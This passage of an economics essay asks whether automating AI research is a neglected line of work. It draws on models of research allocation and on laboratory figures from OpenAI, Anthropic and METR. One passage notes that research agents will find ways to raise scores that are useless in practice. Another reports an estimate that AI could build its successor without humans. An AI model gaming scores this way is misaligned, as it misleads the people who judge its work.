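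If σ is 0.5, researchers and chips work like the bakers and ovens. Someone has to design each experiment and interpret the result, so many of the new chips would sit idle or run poorly chosen experiments. By Acemoglu's formula, improving the chips is then worth only a tenth as much as before, relative to an equal percentage improvement in the researchers' productivity. The theory therefore predicts heavy investment in tools for researchers. These tools will also increase the laboratory's demand for computing power, because each researcher can keep more chips busy.

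If σ is 2, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of people by using more chips. It can test all of a thousand designs instead of thinking hard about which ones to test. Improvements to the chips then become 3.2 times as valuable as before, relative to improvements in the researchers' productivity, and the theory predicts more work on methods that use a lot of computing power. Published estimates of σ for AI laboratories fall on both sides of one, so it is not yet clear which prediction applies.

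Replacing a researcher on a task is a little different from making the researcher more productive, because the laboratory pays for computing power instead of the researcher's time. Suppose a task costs $2,000 when a researcher does it, and an AI system would need $3,000 of computing to do it equally well. Automating the task isn't worthwhile at those prices. If the price of computing halves, the AI system can do the task for $1,500, and the laboratory has a reason to develop it. Higher pay for researchers would have the same effect.

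Evidence from other industries suggests that employers do respond in this way. Acemoglu estimates that each 1% of additional ageing in a country's workforce shifted its inventors about 1.1% towards automation. He also describes research on the Bracero programme, which brought about half a million Mexican workers to American farms. Farm wages didn't noticeably rise after it ended, apparently because farmers adopted machines instead.

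But growing computing power doesn't always make automating researchers the best investment, even when their salaries are very high. A laboratory has to consider the opportunity cost, because a chip that runs an automated researcher can't train the next model or serve customers at the same time. If a laboratory already has more good ideas than it has the computing power to test, saving its researchers' time won't help much. It should instead look for training methods that need less computing power and for better ways to choose experiments. Successful automation could itself cause this shortage of computing power, because thousands of artificial researchers would all need chips for their experiments.

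### A laboratory as its own customer

Inventors in Acemoglu's model need buyers, so important problems can get little research. Acemoglu and Linn mention the argument that companies do too little work on malaria because most of the people who suffer from it can't pay much for a cure. An AI laboratory that automates research doesn't need an outside buyer, because it can use the invention itself. As an illustration, a tool that makes all of an organization's research 10% more productive would be worth about $1 billion a year to a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on research, and about $100,000 a year to a university group with a $1 million budget. The laboratories with the largest research budgets therefore have the strongest incentive to build such tools, as well as the most money to do it.

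The laboratory can also keep much of the benefit of its invention. Usually much of that benefit goes to other people, so companies tend to do less research than society would want. Popp found that the median energy patent saved its users $14.5 million in the long run, while industry spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. A laboratory that uses an automated researcher only on its own projects doesn't have to publish how it works, as it would to get a patent. Staff may still leave and take ideas with them, and rivals may work out something similar, but the laboratory could gain a valuable lead first.

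Outside customers will still draw more effort to some parts of automated research than to others. Many more businesses need software than need help choosing machine learning experiments. Suppose a better coding tool would be worth $1 billion a year inside the laboratory and $5 billion in sales, while a tool for choosing experiments would be worth $2 billion inside and nothing outside. Both would be profitable, but if the laboratory has only one team capable of building them, it will build the coding tool first. The tool for choosing experiments will be delayed without anyone having made a mistake, as abstract algebra was for Shah's imaginary physicist. Path dependence could then lengthen the delay, because each advance in coding tools would make the next one easier.

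The theory of induced innovation therefore predicts that laboratories will put a lot of effort into automating AI research when researchers are the bottleneck, though some parts of the work will come later because they bring in less money. It doesn't by itself predict neglect. In Acemoglu's 2023 model, the market divides scientists between sectors differently from what would be best for society only if profit margins differ between sectors or some costs and benefits fall on outsiders. Neither would make a company overlook something it could profitably use itself. Acemoglu does mention that companies may follow fads and that scientists may choose topics for the sake of their reputations. He suggests representing a fad as a mistaken belief about how productive scientists would be in each sector, but he leaves open how such beliefs arise.

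## Why a valuable line of research can stay neglected

Premise 2 requires that incentives leave valuable lines of research with too few people, and induced innovation alone doesn't explain why they would. Economists have found several ways that researchers can collectively divide their effort badly even when each chooses sensibly for themselves. These explanations have different implications for automated AI research, and one suggests that it attracts too much effort.

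### Work that pays only later

Before about 2010, almost all vehicle research went into petrol engines, although many people expected a large future market for alternatives. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) explains how this could happen even if inventors foresee that market. An inventor who improves electric cars early can't sell many until buyers want them. By then another inventor will probably have built a better version, and patent law often lets the newcomer sell it without paying for the earlier work.

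Acemoglu illustrates this with a model of two technologies over two periods. One technology is in use from the start and the other is idle. A scientist divides a fixed amount of time between them, and each extra hour spent on a technology raises the chance of improving it by less than the hour before. In the second period, the idle technology may replace the one in use. If someone else improves on the scientist's invention before then, the scientist earns nothing more from it.

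Suppose that the chance of success is √*x*, where *x* is the share of time spent. Suppose also that the idle technology has a 50% chance of coming into use, that other people have a 50% chance of improving on the invention, and that each improvement raises quality by 50%.

1. An improvement to the technology in use pays in the first period. It pays again in the second only if the technology stays in use and nobody improves on the invention, so the scientist expects 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 periods of income.
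2. An improvement to the idle technology pays only if that technology comes into use and nobody improves on the invention. The scientist expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 periods of income.
3. The scientist does best when the last hour spent on each technology is worth the same, which means 1.25/√*x* = 0.25/√(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of time on the technology in use. The idle technology then gets (0.25/1.25)² = 0.04 hours for every hour on the other, or 3.8% of the total.
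4. A planner who cares about everybody also counts what other people build on the invention, which is worth 1.5 times as much. For the planner, the two values are 1.25 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.625 and 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.625.
5. The planner would therefore spend (0.625/1.625)² ≈ 0.148 hours on the idle technology for every hour on the other, or 12.9% of the total.

The gap between the scientist's choice and the planner's depends on how quickly other people improve on an invention. If others never did, both would allocate 10% of research time to the idle technology. If others always did, the scientist would allocate none and the planner about 15.5%.

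By the definition used here, the idle technology is neglected, because one more hour on it would be worth almost twice as much to society as one more hour on the other. But the scientist's choice lowers the total value of the research by only about 1.4%. A line of research can therefore get less than a third of the effort that would be best for society without leaving a large gain for later. The example assumes that both technologies have equal potential, and the loss would be greater if the idle one had more.

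Acemoglu also built a fuller model in which many identical scientists compete, and all of them may end up working on the technology in use. When technologies replace one another often enough, moving a few scientists to the substitutes would raise long-run growth. Scientists with unusual skills, interests or beliefs partly correct the problem by choosing work that others avoid. Acemoglu sees this as a possible reason to have universities and other non-profit research centres, since a company maximising profit would steer such scientists back to the technology in use. He cautions that even if earlier work on alternative fuels would have been worthwhile, that doesn't prove it was the better choice at the time.

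An AI laboratory faces a similar choice when deciding whether to build research tools that today's models aren't reliable enough to use. For example, it could design a way for models to plan a year-long research programme, but it has little reason to start now if rivals will probably have something better by the time models can carry out such a plan. Acemoglu's argument therefore implies that laboratories will neglect the parts of automated AI research that will be useful only with later models, but not tools that save researchers' time this month.

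The prediction also depends on who makes the later improvements. A laboratory that expects its own staff to make them will keep the gains, and in the worked example its best choice would rise from about 4% towards 13%. A start-up that builds research tools around other companies' models is less likely to keep the gains, so neglect is more likely there than in a large laboratory.

### Racing for the best and quickest problems

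Competition can also draw too many people into the most rewarding work. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives an example with two researchers, two periods and two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in a given period. Two researchers working on the same problem have only a 1/2 chance between them, because they partly duplicate each other's work. In the second period, both researchers work on the most valuable unsolved problem.

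If the two researchers start on different problems, the expected value of what they solve over the two periods is about 2.55. If they both start on the more valuable problem, it is 2.50. A planner would therefore split them up. But once one researcher has chosen the valuable problem, the other expects about 1.25 from joining in and only 0.90 from working on the lesser problem. In the first period, the newcomer raises the chance of a solution from 3/8 to 1/2, which adds 3/8 to the expected value for society. But the newcomer's own expected reward is 3/4, half of the total, and the difference comes out of the other researcher's expected reward.

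In Hopenhayn and Squintani's full model, which has many researchers and problems, too many people work on "hot" problems and too few on the rest, even when inventors collect the full social value of their work. A problem is hot if it offers a high expected return on each researcher's time, so a problem can be hot because it is easy or cheap. In a version where researchers never change problems, the best allocation produces up to about 20% more value than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect much larger losses when researchers can move, because researchers then use up the best problems too soon and spend more on switching. The bias disappears if researchers don't get in each other's way and can switch for free, since everybody should then work on the best problem.

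This sort of neglect only weakly supports the idea of a hidden overhang. In the model, the problems that get too little effort are the less rewarding ones, and everybody knows what each problem is worth. Moving effort into them later would bring some gains, but probably not a burst of progress.

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) describes two related distortions. Firms race towards projects that are easy but less valuable, and they take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger part of the value. Patents and prizes may not correct these distortions even if they produce the right total amount of research, because a good policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. An earlier abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted, says that such policies may even do worse than no policy.

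*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) shows how a crowded field makes quick projects more attractive. Suppose that in a pandemic a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6 when neither exists, and that whichever comes second is worth half as much. Developing the vaccine first gives a total of 13, compared with 11 for the drug first. But if a firm is twice as likely to finish the drug in any given month, the drug has better immediate prospects, since 2 × 6 is more than 10. A firm with no rivals might still start with the vaccine, because it can develop the drug afterwards and collect that reward too. A firm with 19 equal rivals has only a one-in-twenty chance of winning the second reward, so it has more reason to start with the drug.

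Bryan and colleagues then used projects that companies started in the first half of 2020, mostly before governments offered large subsidies for Covid vaccines, to estimate the size of the distortion. They calculated that a planner would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more working on new compounds. Most of the vaccine gap arose because firms keep only part of a vaccine's value to society, but 10.2% remained even when they were assumed to keep all of it.

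Automated AI research looks like a hot line of research, because a laboratory that succeeded could gain a large lead over its rivals. Racing should therefore lead laboratories to put too much effort into the line as a whole, which counts against premise 3, that automated AI research or some part of it is neglected. Within the line, racing should lead them to favour whatever they can finish soonest. For example, a tool that finds bugs might take three months to build, while one that judges which research questions are worth asking might take three years. A laboratory with a secure lead could build the slower tool first if it was more valuable, but one with several close rivals would find that harder to justify.

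### Careers, funding and gatekeepers

University researchers care about grants, promotion and the opinion of their colleagues at least as much as about sales. A funder can try to change what they study by offering money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, usually lets scientists propose almost anything, but it also regularly invites applications on particular topics.

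In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate what it costs to redirect a scientist. He compared how much scientists responded to the money on offer with how much they responded to the topic's similarity to their earlier work. He also accounted for the competition they expected, since a large grant on a popular topic attracts more rivals, which may deter some scientists from applying.

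Similarity between a scientist's old and new topics mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 1% more expected funding changes how similar the new topic is to the old one by about 0.1%. If that held for large sums, doubling the money would change it by only about 7%. According to a draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the funding, or about $1 million more a year.

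High switching costs don't prove that scientists are working on the wrong things. A biologist who changes topic has to learn new techniques and may waste some old expertise, and these are losses to society too. Myers found that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as ordinary ones, and that scientists who changed direction tended to stay with the new topic. According to the slides, being stuck in a field can also be useful if the field becomes valuable later. Reluctance to move would then partly offset the problem in Acemoglu's model, because some people would still be working on the idle technology when it was needed. But if a topic suddenly becomes more valuable, high switching costs can leave it short of people for years.

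Established leaders may also make a field hard to enter. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examined what happened to the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists after their premature deaths between 1975 and 2003. According to Inside Higher Ed, the study judged each field's vitality by its publications and federal funding. An early or sudden death helps researchers study this question because it removes a leading scientist for reasons that probably have little to do with how promising the field is.

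After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more on average. In the 2019 version, Azoulay and colleagues report that this additional work was disproportionately likely to be highly cited and often came from scientists new to the field. They conclude that newcomers face intellectual, social and resource barriers, and that stars hold on to their positions "a bit too long".

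This is good evidence that leading figures discourage some valuable work, but the average effect is fairly small. It also doesn't show that whole topics were overlooked. The newcomers often brought outside ideas to the field's mainstream questions, so the leading figures seem to have kept out new approaches more than new questions.

Young scientists may learn to choose safe topics before they meet any such barrier. In *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026), the biologist Brandon Ogbunu recalls visiting graduate schools in 2003, when a prospective adviser laid out the next ten years of his life, telling him to pick a virus family, then a related one, and then apply for a grant to start a laboratory. Funders that choose the topics themselves can also get the balance wrong. Coburn notes in *Why researchers change direction* that as biomedical funding became more targeted, some diseases received more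 money than others relative to the harm they cause.

Academic incentives are likely to make researchers neglect the parts of automated AI research that don't fit neatly into an existing field. For example, working out how good researchers choose experiments might need both people who build models and people who study scientists. A doctoral student who wanted to spend three years on it could struggle to find a supervisor, a suitable journal and enough computing power.

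These pressures should be weaker inside an AI company. Managers can move staff to a new project without waiting for a grant round, and high pay can make up for the trouble of changing topic. People who train neural networks may also be able to switch more easily than biologists, though researchers in many fields face some penalty for moving. But if a few senior people at the company decide which experiments get computing power, a junior researcher with an unfashionable idea may be no better off than an outsider in a star's field.

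### Lock-in to a shared method

A method can also keep its lead because many people already use it and others benefit from using the same tools. This kind of lock-in differs from path dependence, which comes from past inventions. Acemoglu's 2011 paper mentions a related literature, including work by Brian Arthur and by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, which explains lock-in by learning through use and by the habits and constraints of organisations.

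Suppose 10,000 researchers use an established method that is worth 5 units a year to each of them, plus 1 unit for every thousand people who use it, because users share software, specialised chips and experienced colleagues. A newer method is worth 8 units, plus the same bonus for every thousand of its own users. Each researcher now gets 15 units a year and would get only about 8 by switching alone, but 18 if everyone switched.

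Nobody in this example has made a mistake, and they may all know that the new method is better. If about 3,500 of them switched together, the two methods would be equally attractive, and if a few more joined them, the rest would want to follow. The field could then switch quite quickly after years of hardly any movement. This kind of neglect resembles a hidden overhang more closely than neglect caused by racing does, because the unused method may be much better than the one in use. It would also be hard to detect, since a method with few users has poor tools and will probably look worse in a direct comparison.

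Keeping most researchers on one method may be the best choice if they learn enough from one another. According to Myers, the economist Samuel Kortum, commenting on Acemoglu's 2011 model, asked how the discouragement from competition compares with the benefit of learning from more scientists.

In automated AI research, lock-in would lead laboratories to put much effort into automating the methods they already use and little into finding different ones. An automated researcher trained on existing papers and code might have the same bias. Musser includes AI among the forces that favour well-tested approaches in science. Automation could then speed up work on established methods and increase their lead over alternatives.

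A large laboratory is partly protected from lock-in because it can write its own software and move hundreds of people to a new method at once. It may still be reluctant to abandon billions of dollars' worth of chips that suit the established method. Lock-in is weaker when a new method can run on the same equipment, since a small team can then show that it works before anyone else has to switch.

### Why somebody doesn't simply fill the gap

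The old objection to premise 2 is that somebody would already have filled a large, profitable gap. This objection works only when a person or company that could fill the gap would gain enough from doing so.

Suppose a new training method would be worth $10 billion to the AI industry and cost $500 million to develop. A laboratory that could keep 10% of the value would receive $1 billion, so it should develop the method. But if rivals would copy the method within weeks and leave the laboratory with 3%, it would receive only $300 million and should work on something else. In that case, no laboratory would have a reason to develop the method, even if they all knew about it.

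The explanations above give other reasons why people might leave a gap open. The inventor of an idle technology expects other people to collect the income from it. A young scientist bears the whole burden of changing topic but gets only part of the benefit. In the lock-in example, thousands of people would gain from moving together, but none would gain from moving first. Hopenhayn and Squintani say their result arises because nobody owns an unsolved problem. Patents cover only solutions, so a researcher cannot profit from leaving a good problem for somebody else or from keeping a crowd away from it.

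*Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) estimates how much countries lose when research in one industry helps others. It uses citations among more than 36 million patents to map which technologies build on which. A country that cares about long-term growth should put more effort into technologies that many others depend on, even though their inventors may receive little of the benefit.

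They found that technologies that should get more research do tend to get more, which supports the objection. But they estimated that the United States could still gain the equivalent of a permanent 28.8% rise in consumption by allocating research as efficiently as Japan did in 2010–2014. Semiconductors were among the technologies that got too little research in the United States. These results depend on a model of economic growth and on citations as a measure of how inventions help one another, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. They also compare broad classes of technology, so they can't show whether one part of AI research is neglected.

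The objection is strong against the claim that automated AI research as a whole is neglected, because a large laboratory can use the results itself. It is weaker for methods that rivals could easily copy, or for work that would mostly help later researchers elsewhere. It is also weaker when the people with an idea can't act on it, such as an academic who would gain a great deal from a successful experiment but can't afford the computing power to run it.

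The objection also assumes that people know about the gap. Gatekeeping and lock-in make that less likely, because fewer people then work close enough to a gap to notice it. Racing makes it more likely for automated AI research as a whole, because many well-funded teams are looking for an advantage.

| Why effort may go to the wrong place | Prediction for automated AI research | When the prediction fails |
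|---|---|---|
| The work pays only later | Too little effort on tools that need better models than today's | The laboratory keeps the gains from later improvements, or the tools are already useful |
| Rivals race for the best and quickest problems | Too much effort on the line as a whole, but too little on its slower parts | One laboratory has a secure lead, rivals cooperate, or researchers don't duplicate work and can switch freely |
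| Careers, funding and gatekeepers discourage change | Too little effort on work that falls between fields, mainly in universities | Employers can redirect staff cheaply, and newcomers can get computing power |
| Everybody relies on the same method | Too little effort on finding alternatives to current ways of building AI | A new method works with existing tools, or one organisation can switch on its own |

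## Where AI research effort goes, and whether automated AI research is neglected

Economic models of racing predict that AI companies will crowd into automated AI research as a whole but leave some of its slower parts understaffed. Premise 3 of the case for a hidden overhang depends only on the understaffing. The available evidence covers what AI researchers have worked on since about 2010 and what the largest laboratories now publish about their own research.

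### How AI research narrowed

Around 2020, several researchers warned that the field was converging on *deep learning*, a family of methods that train many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Sara Hooker, then at Google, described one cause in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the computers and software of its time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. One of her examples was capsule networks, a proposed alternative for recognising images. Their calculations ran poorly on the available chips, so anyone who tried them might have blamed the idea for the slow results.

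*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, looked for this narrowing in the text of AI papers and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in the preceding years. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than university research and tended to use methods that need a lot of data and computing power, but it received more citations.

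Companies were gaining influence over the field at the same time. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Notable models also come from only a few countries. Stanford HAI (2026), an institute that publishes a yearly index of AI statistics, counted 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

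Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar complaint in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the success of *scaling*, or training similar models with ever more data and computing power, had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving the industry with more companies than ideas. He also pointed out that the experiments behind the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, needed no more than 64 chips from 2017. By that standard, many groups could afford to test a new idea, even if they couldn't afford to build a leading product with it.

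Sutskever has a commercial reason to say this, since his company pitches new ideas to investors rather than size. But investors have given it about $3 billion, which suggests that unusual methods can attract funding. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

This evidence shows that AI research became concentrated, but not that researchers neglected the alternatives. Scaling worked very well during these years, and if an extra million dollars achieved more when spent on language models than on anything else, the field was right to concentrate. The figures on papers and doctorates also cover broad topics, and none of them includes automated AI research as a topic.

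### When few people worked on automating AI research

Researchers have long tried to automate one part of AI design. In *neural architecture search*, a program proposes network designs, trains each one, and uses the scores to propose better ones. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google ran a well-known version in 2016, using 800 graphics chips to try 12,800 designs for an image-recognition test. By 2023 there was enough of this work for a survey called *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers*.

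So plenty of people were working on this one part. But the programs mostly chose from components people had written, to optimize a score people had picked. They couldn't suggest a new question, write the code for an unfamiliar experiment or explain why a training run had failed. Hardly anyone was working on automating those tasks.

The dates of the standard tests support this. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark collects launch dates and scores for several tests of skills that AI researchers use. The oldest of the main tests he describes dates only from late 2023.

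| Test | Task | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems that users reported in software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | About 21.5% on the hardest tasks (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 past machine learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

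Little effort went into automated AI research before 2023, but that may have been justified, because the returns were probably poor at the time. A laboratory that had tried to build an automated researcher out of GPT-3.5 would probably have wasted its money. According to Clark's summary of measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, in 2022 GPT-3.5 could do software tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and in 2023 GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks. The models succeeded half the time on tasks of these lengths. So although a sharp rise in scores once people paid attention might look like a catch-up gain, it doesn't necessarily show that the work had been badly neglected.

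Scores also rose partly because models were improving at many things during those years, so only some of the gain can have come from people turning their attention to research skills. The case for earlier neglect is stronger for the tests themselves. Writing CORE-Bench required some published papers and their code, but not a capable model. If researchers had written such tests in 2020, the first models would have failed them, but the field would have had a trend line three or four years sooner.

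### What the laboratories are doing now

By 2025, automating AI research was an explicit company goal with a deadline. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted the company would have AI systems working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced ones by March 2028. It added that such a system had long been a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

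OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post backs this up with internal records:

- By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices that OpenAI charges outside customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day.
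- AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, they had worked less than people did in total.
- Each person who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since records began in January 2025.

The first two figures come close to measuring effort directly. For the median user, $600 a day comes to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list price, and the company counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. Hours of agent time also aren't equivalent to hours of human time, because an agent may spend a whole night on something a person would have abandoned after ten minutes. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot, so agents may account for only part of the rise in experiments.

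Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It also proposes ways to track how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), put "leads" in quotation marks. The caution seems fair, because people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. If those ratings were biased toward Claude, both figures would be too high, but the bias would have to change between February and August to produce the rise.

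Other figures from Anthropic support this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

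Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a risk report that February. It also pointed to earlier METR research on how badly people judge such things.

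The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR analysed internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that much of the increase came from AI assistance. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

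New companies also aim to automate AI research. Clark reports that Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to do so, and that a start-up called Mirendil wants to build systems that excel at AI research. He thinks there is at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He also writes that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into organisations that aim to automate AI research. That much money is going to these organisations, but most of it pays for other things, such as chips that serve customers, so the figure greatly overstates what they spend on automating AI research.

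The figures come mainly from two companies that want to look advanced, and they measure results more often than effort. Even so, it would be very hard to argue that few people have tried to automate AI research. A company that announces a deadline, builds systems to track its progress and lets its researchers spend hundreds of dollars a day on this work is usually not neglecting it.

### Paleka's reverse thesis

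AI researcher Daniel Paleka thinks hidden overhangs will build up everywhere except in AI research. He argues this in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), which begins by asking why AI progress seemed so much more obvious in coding than in other work.

He answers that the AI industry is small and can't have many priorities. Every company that seriously wants to win the race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Until extra effort on that job starts to yield less, automating anything else makes sense only as a way to raise capital or earn money. Research tasks therefore get constant attention. If they are slow to automate, it is because they are hard to automate, since it would be odd if people across the industry had missed easy gains.

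Companies are automating AI research before other kinds of work. Once they have done so, they will have good reason to automate the rest quickly, so the change will feel more abrupt to a teacher or a novelist than to an AI researcher. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models are "severely underelicited" in tasks unrelated to AI research. He means that the models could do far more of this work if talented people spent time getting them to do it, but those people will be busy improving abilities that speed up research.

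Paleka supports this with a history of how models gained their abilities. At first, developers trained each system for a particular task. Then, from about 2019 to 2023, they trained models on large amounts of internet text, and the models improved at almost everything, whether or not anyone had planned it. Since then, improvement has again depended on which abilities developers choose to train with carefully selected data and practice environments. He expects some further abilities to appear unplanned, but fewer than before, because the abilities models still lack are more specialised and less related to one another.

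Christiano's case for smooth progress depended on developers selecting specifically for research ability, and Paleka gives a reason to think they do. Toner and colleagues give another reason, which is that the people who build the models know AI research tasks better than any other kind of work, so they develop and test new models on those tasks. One employee at their workshop had used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

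The exception for earning money may be larger than Paleka suggests. AI companies need revenue to pay for chips, and most of their customers don't do AI research. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that as agents spread through Anthropic, the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. That could mean companies are already giving attention to ordinary office work. It could also be a small example of the rapid catch-up Paleka expects, with Anthropic's staff among the first to get more out of the models.

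The laboratories' figures rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but this doesn't refute Paleka's prediction of steady progress, because the share of tasks that a model can lead may jump even if its underlying ability rises smoothly. If 100 research tasks have difficulties spread evenly from 50 to 60, a model that starts with an ability of 50 and gains five points a month can lead none of them at first, half after one month, and all after two. Paleka also claims only that AI research will advance more steadily than other work. He says he doesn't know whether its progress will be smooth throughout, because that depends on how much other things hold research back.

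The bigger problem is that a laboratory could work constantly on automating research and still neglect some of the tasks involved, because it could spend nearly all of its effort on the ones that are quickest to check.

### Choosing questions

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into engineering tasks, such as writing code and monitoring experiments, and scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas get computing power. When they held their workshop in July 2025, AI seemed most useful for engineering. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later listed more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one.

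OpenAI used Epoch AI's list to classify the text that its researchers' agents produced. Every category grew between January and August 2026, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds, because plans are short and would account for little of the text even if agents did all the planning. For example, the decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for one experiment may run to thousands of lines.

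Anthropic's account is more informative because it compares quality. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still falls far short of them in choosing goals. To measure judgement on a smaller scale, Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

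Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. It also concerns the next step within a session, which is easier than deciding what a team should study for the next year. But at least one laboratory is measuring this skill, and it has found a quick way to do so. Records of old projects contain thousands of decisions with known results, so nobody has to wait a year to grade each answer.

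A skill that lags behind may be hard to automate, or automating it may have been unprofitable until recently. Choosing experiments well is of little use to a model that can't run them, but it has become more useful now that models can run many. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan. The theory of induced innovation predicts that a company will then try harder to automate judgement, because judgement is in short supply.

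### Judging results that are hard to check

Clark's examples of rapid progress include writing *kernels*, the code a chip runs to carry out a basic operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. He notes that this work suits AI unusually well because a computer can easily check whether the new code gives the right answer and how fast it runs. Results are also easy to check in Anthropic's long-running test of research skill, in which each new model tries to make a small training program run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

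Progress has been slower on more open-ended tasks. In PostTrainBench, an AI system has to train a small, freely available language model to do better on standard tests, and its score is an average across several models and tests. By April 2026, the best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions trained by professional developers scored 51%. This task also has a numerical score, so the difficulty of checking results can't explain the whole gap. The AI systems had to make more choices, and they were compared with versions that had taken experts much longer to produce.

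An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how far agents can get on a research problem with a clear score. The agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' best method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

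This suggests that the scarce skill in such projects is telling whether a good score reflects a useful result. An agent that can raise almost any score will also find ways to raise it that are useless in practice, so laboratories need to get better at judging results as their agents improve. The need is already visible at Anthropic. According to Wilmers and colleagues, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked by August 2026, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

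Laboratories are doing some work on this problem. Toner and colleagues report that developers already use language models at massive scale to judge the work of other models, for example to filter training data and grade answers. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. But judging a research result is harder than judging one answer or one code change, and success with the easier tasks could hide a lack of work on the harder one.

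### Long experiments

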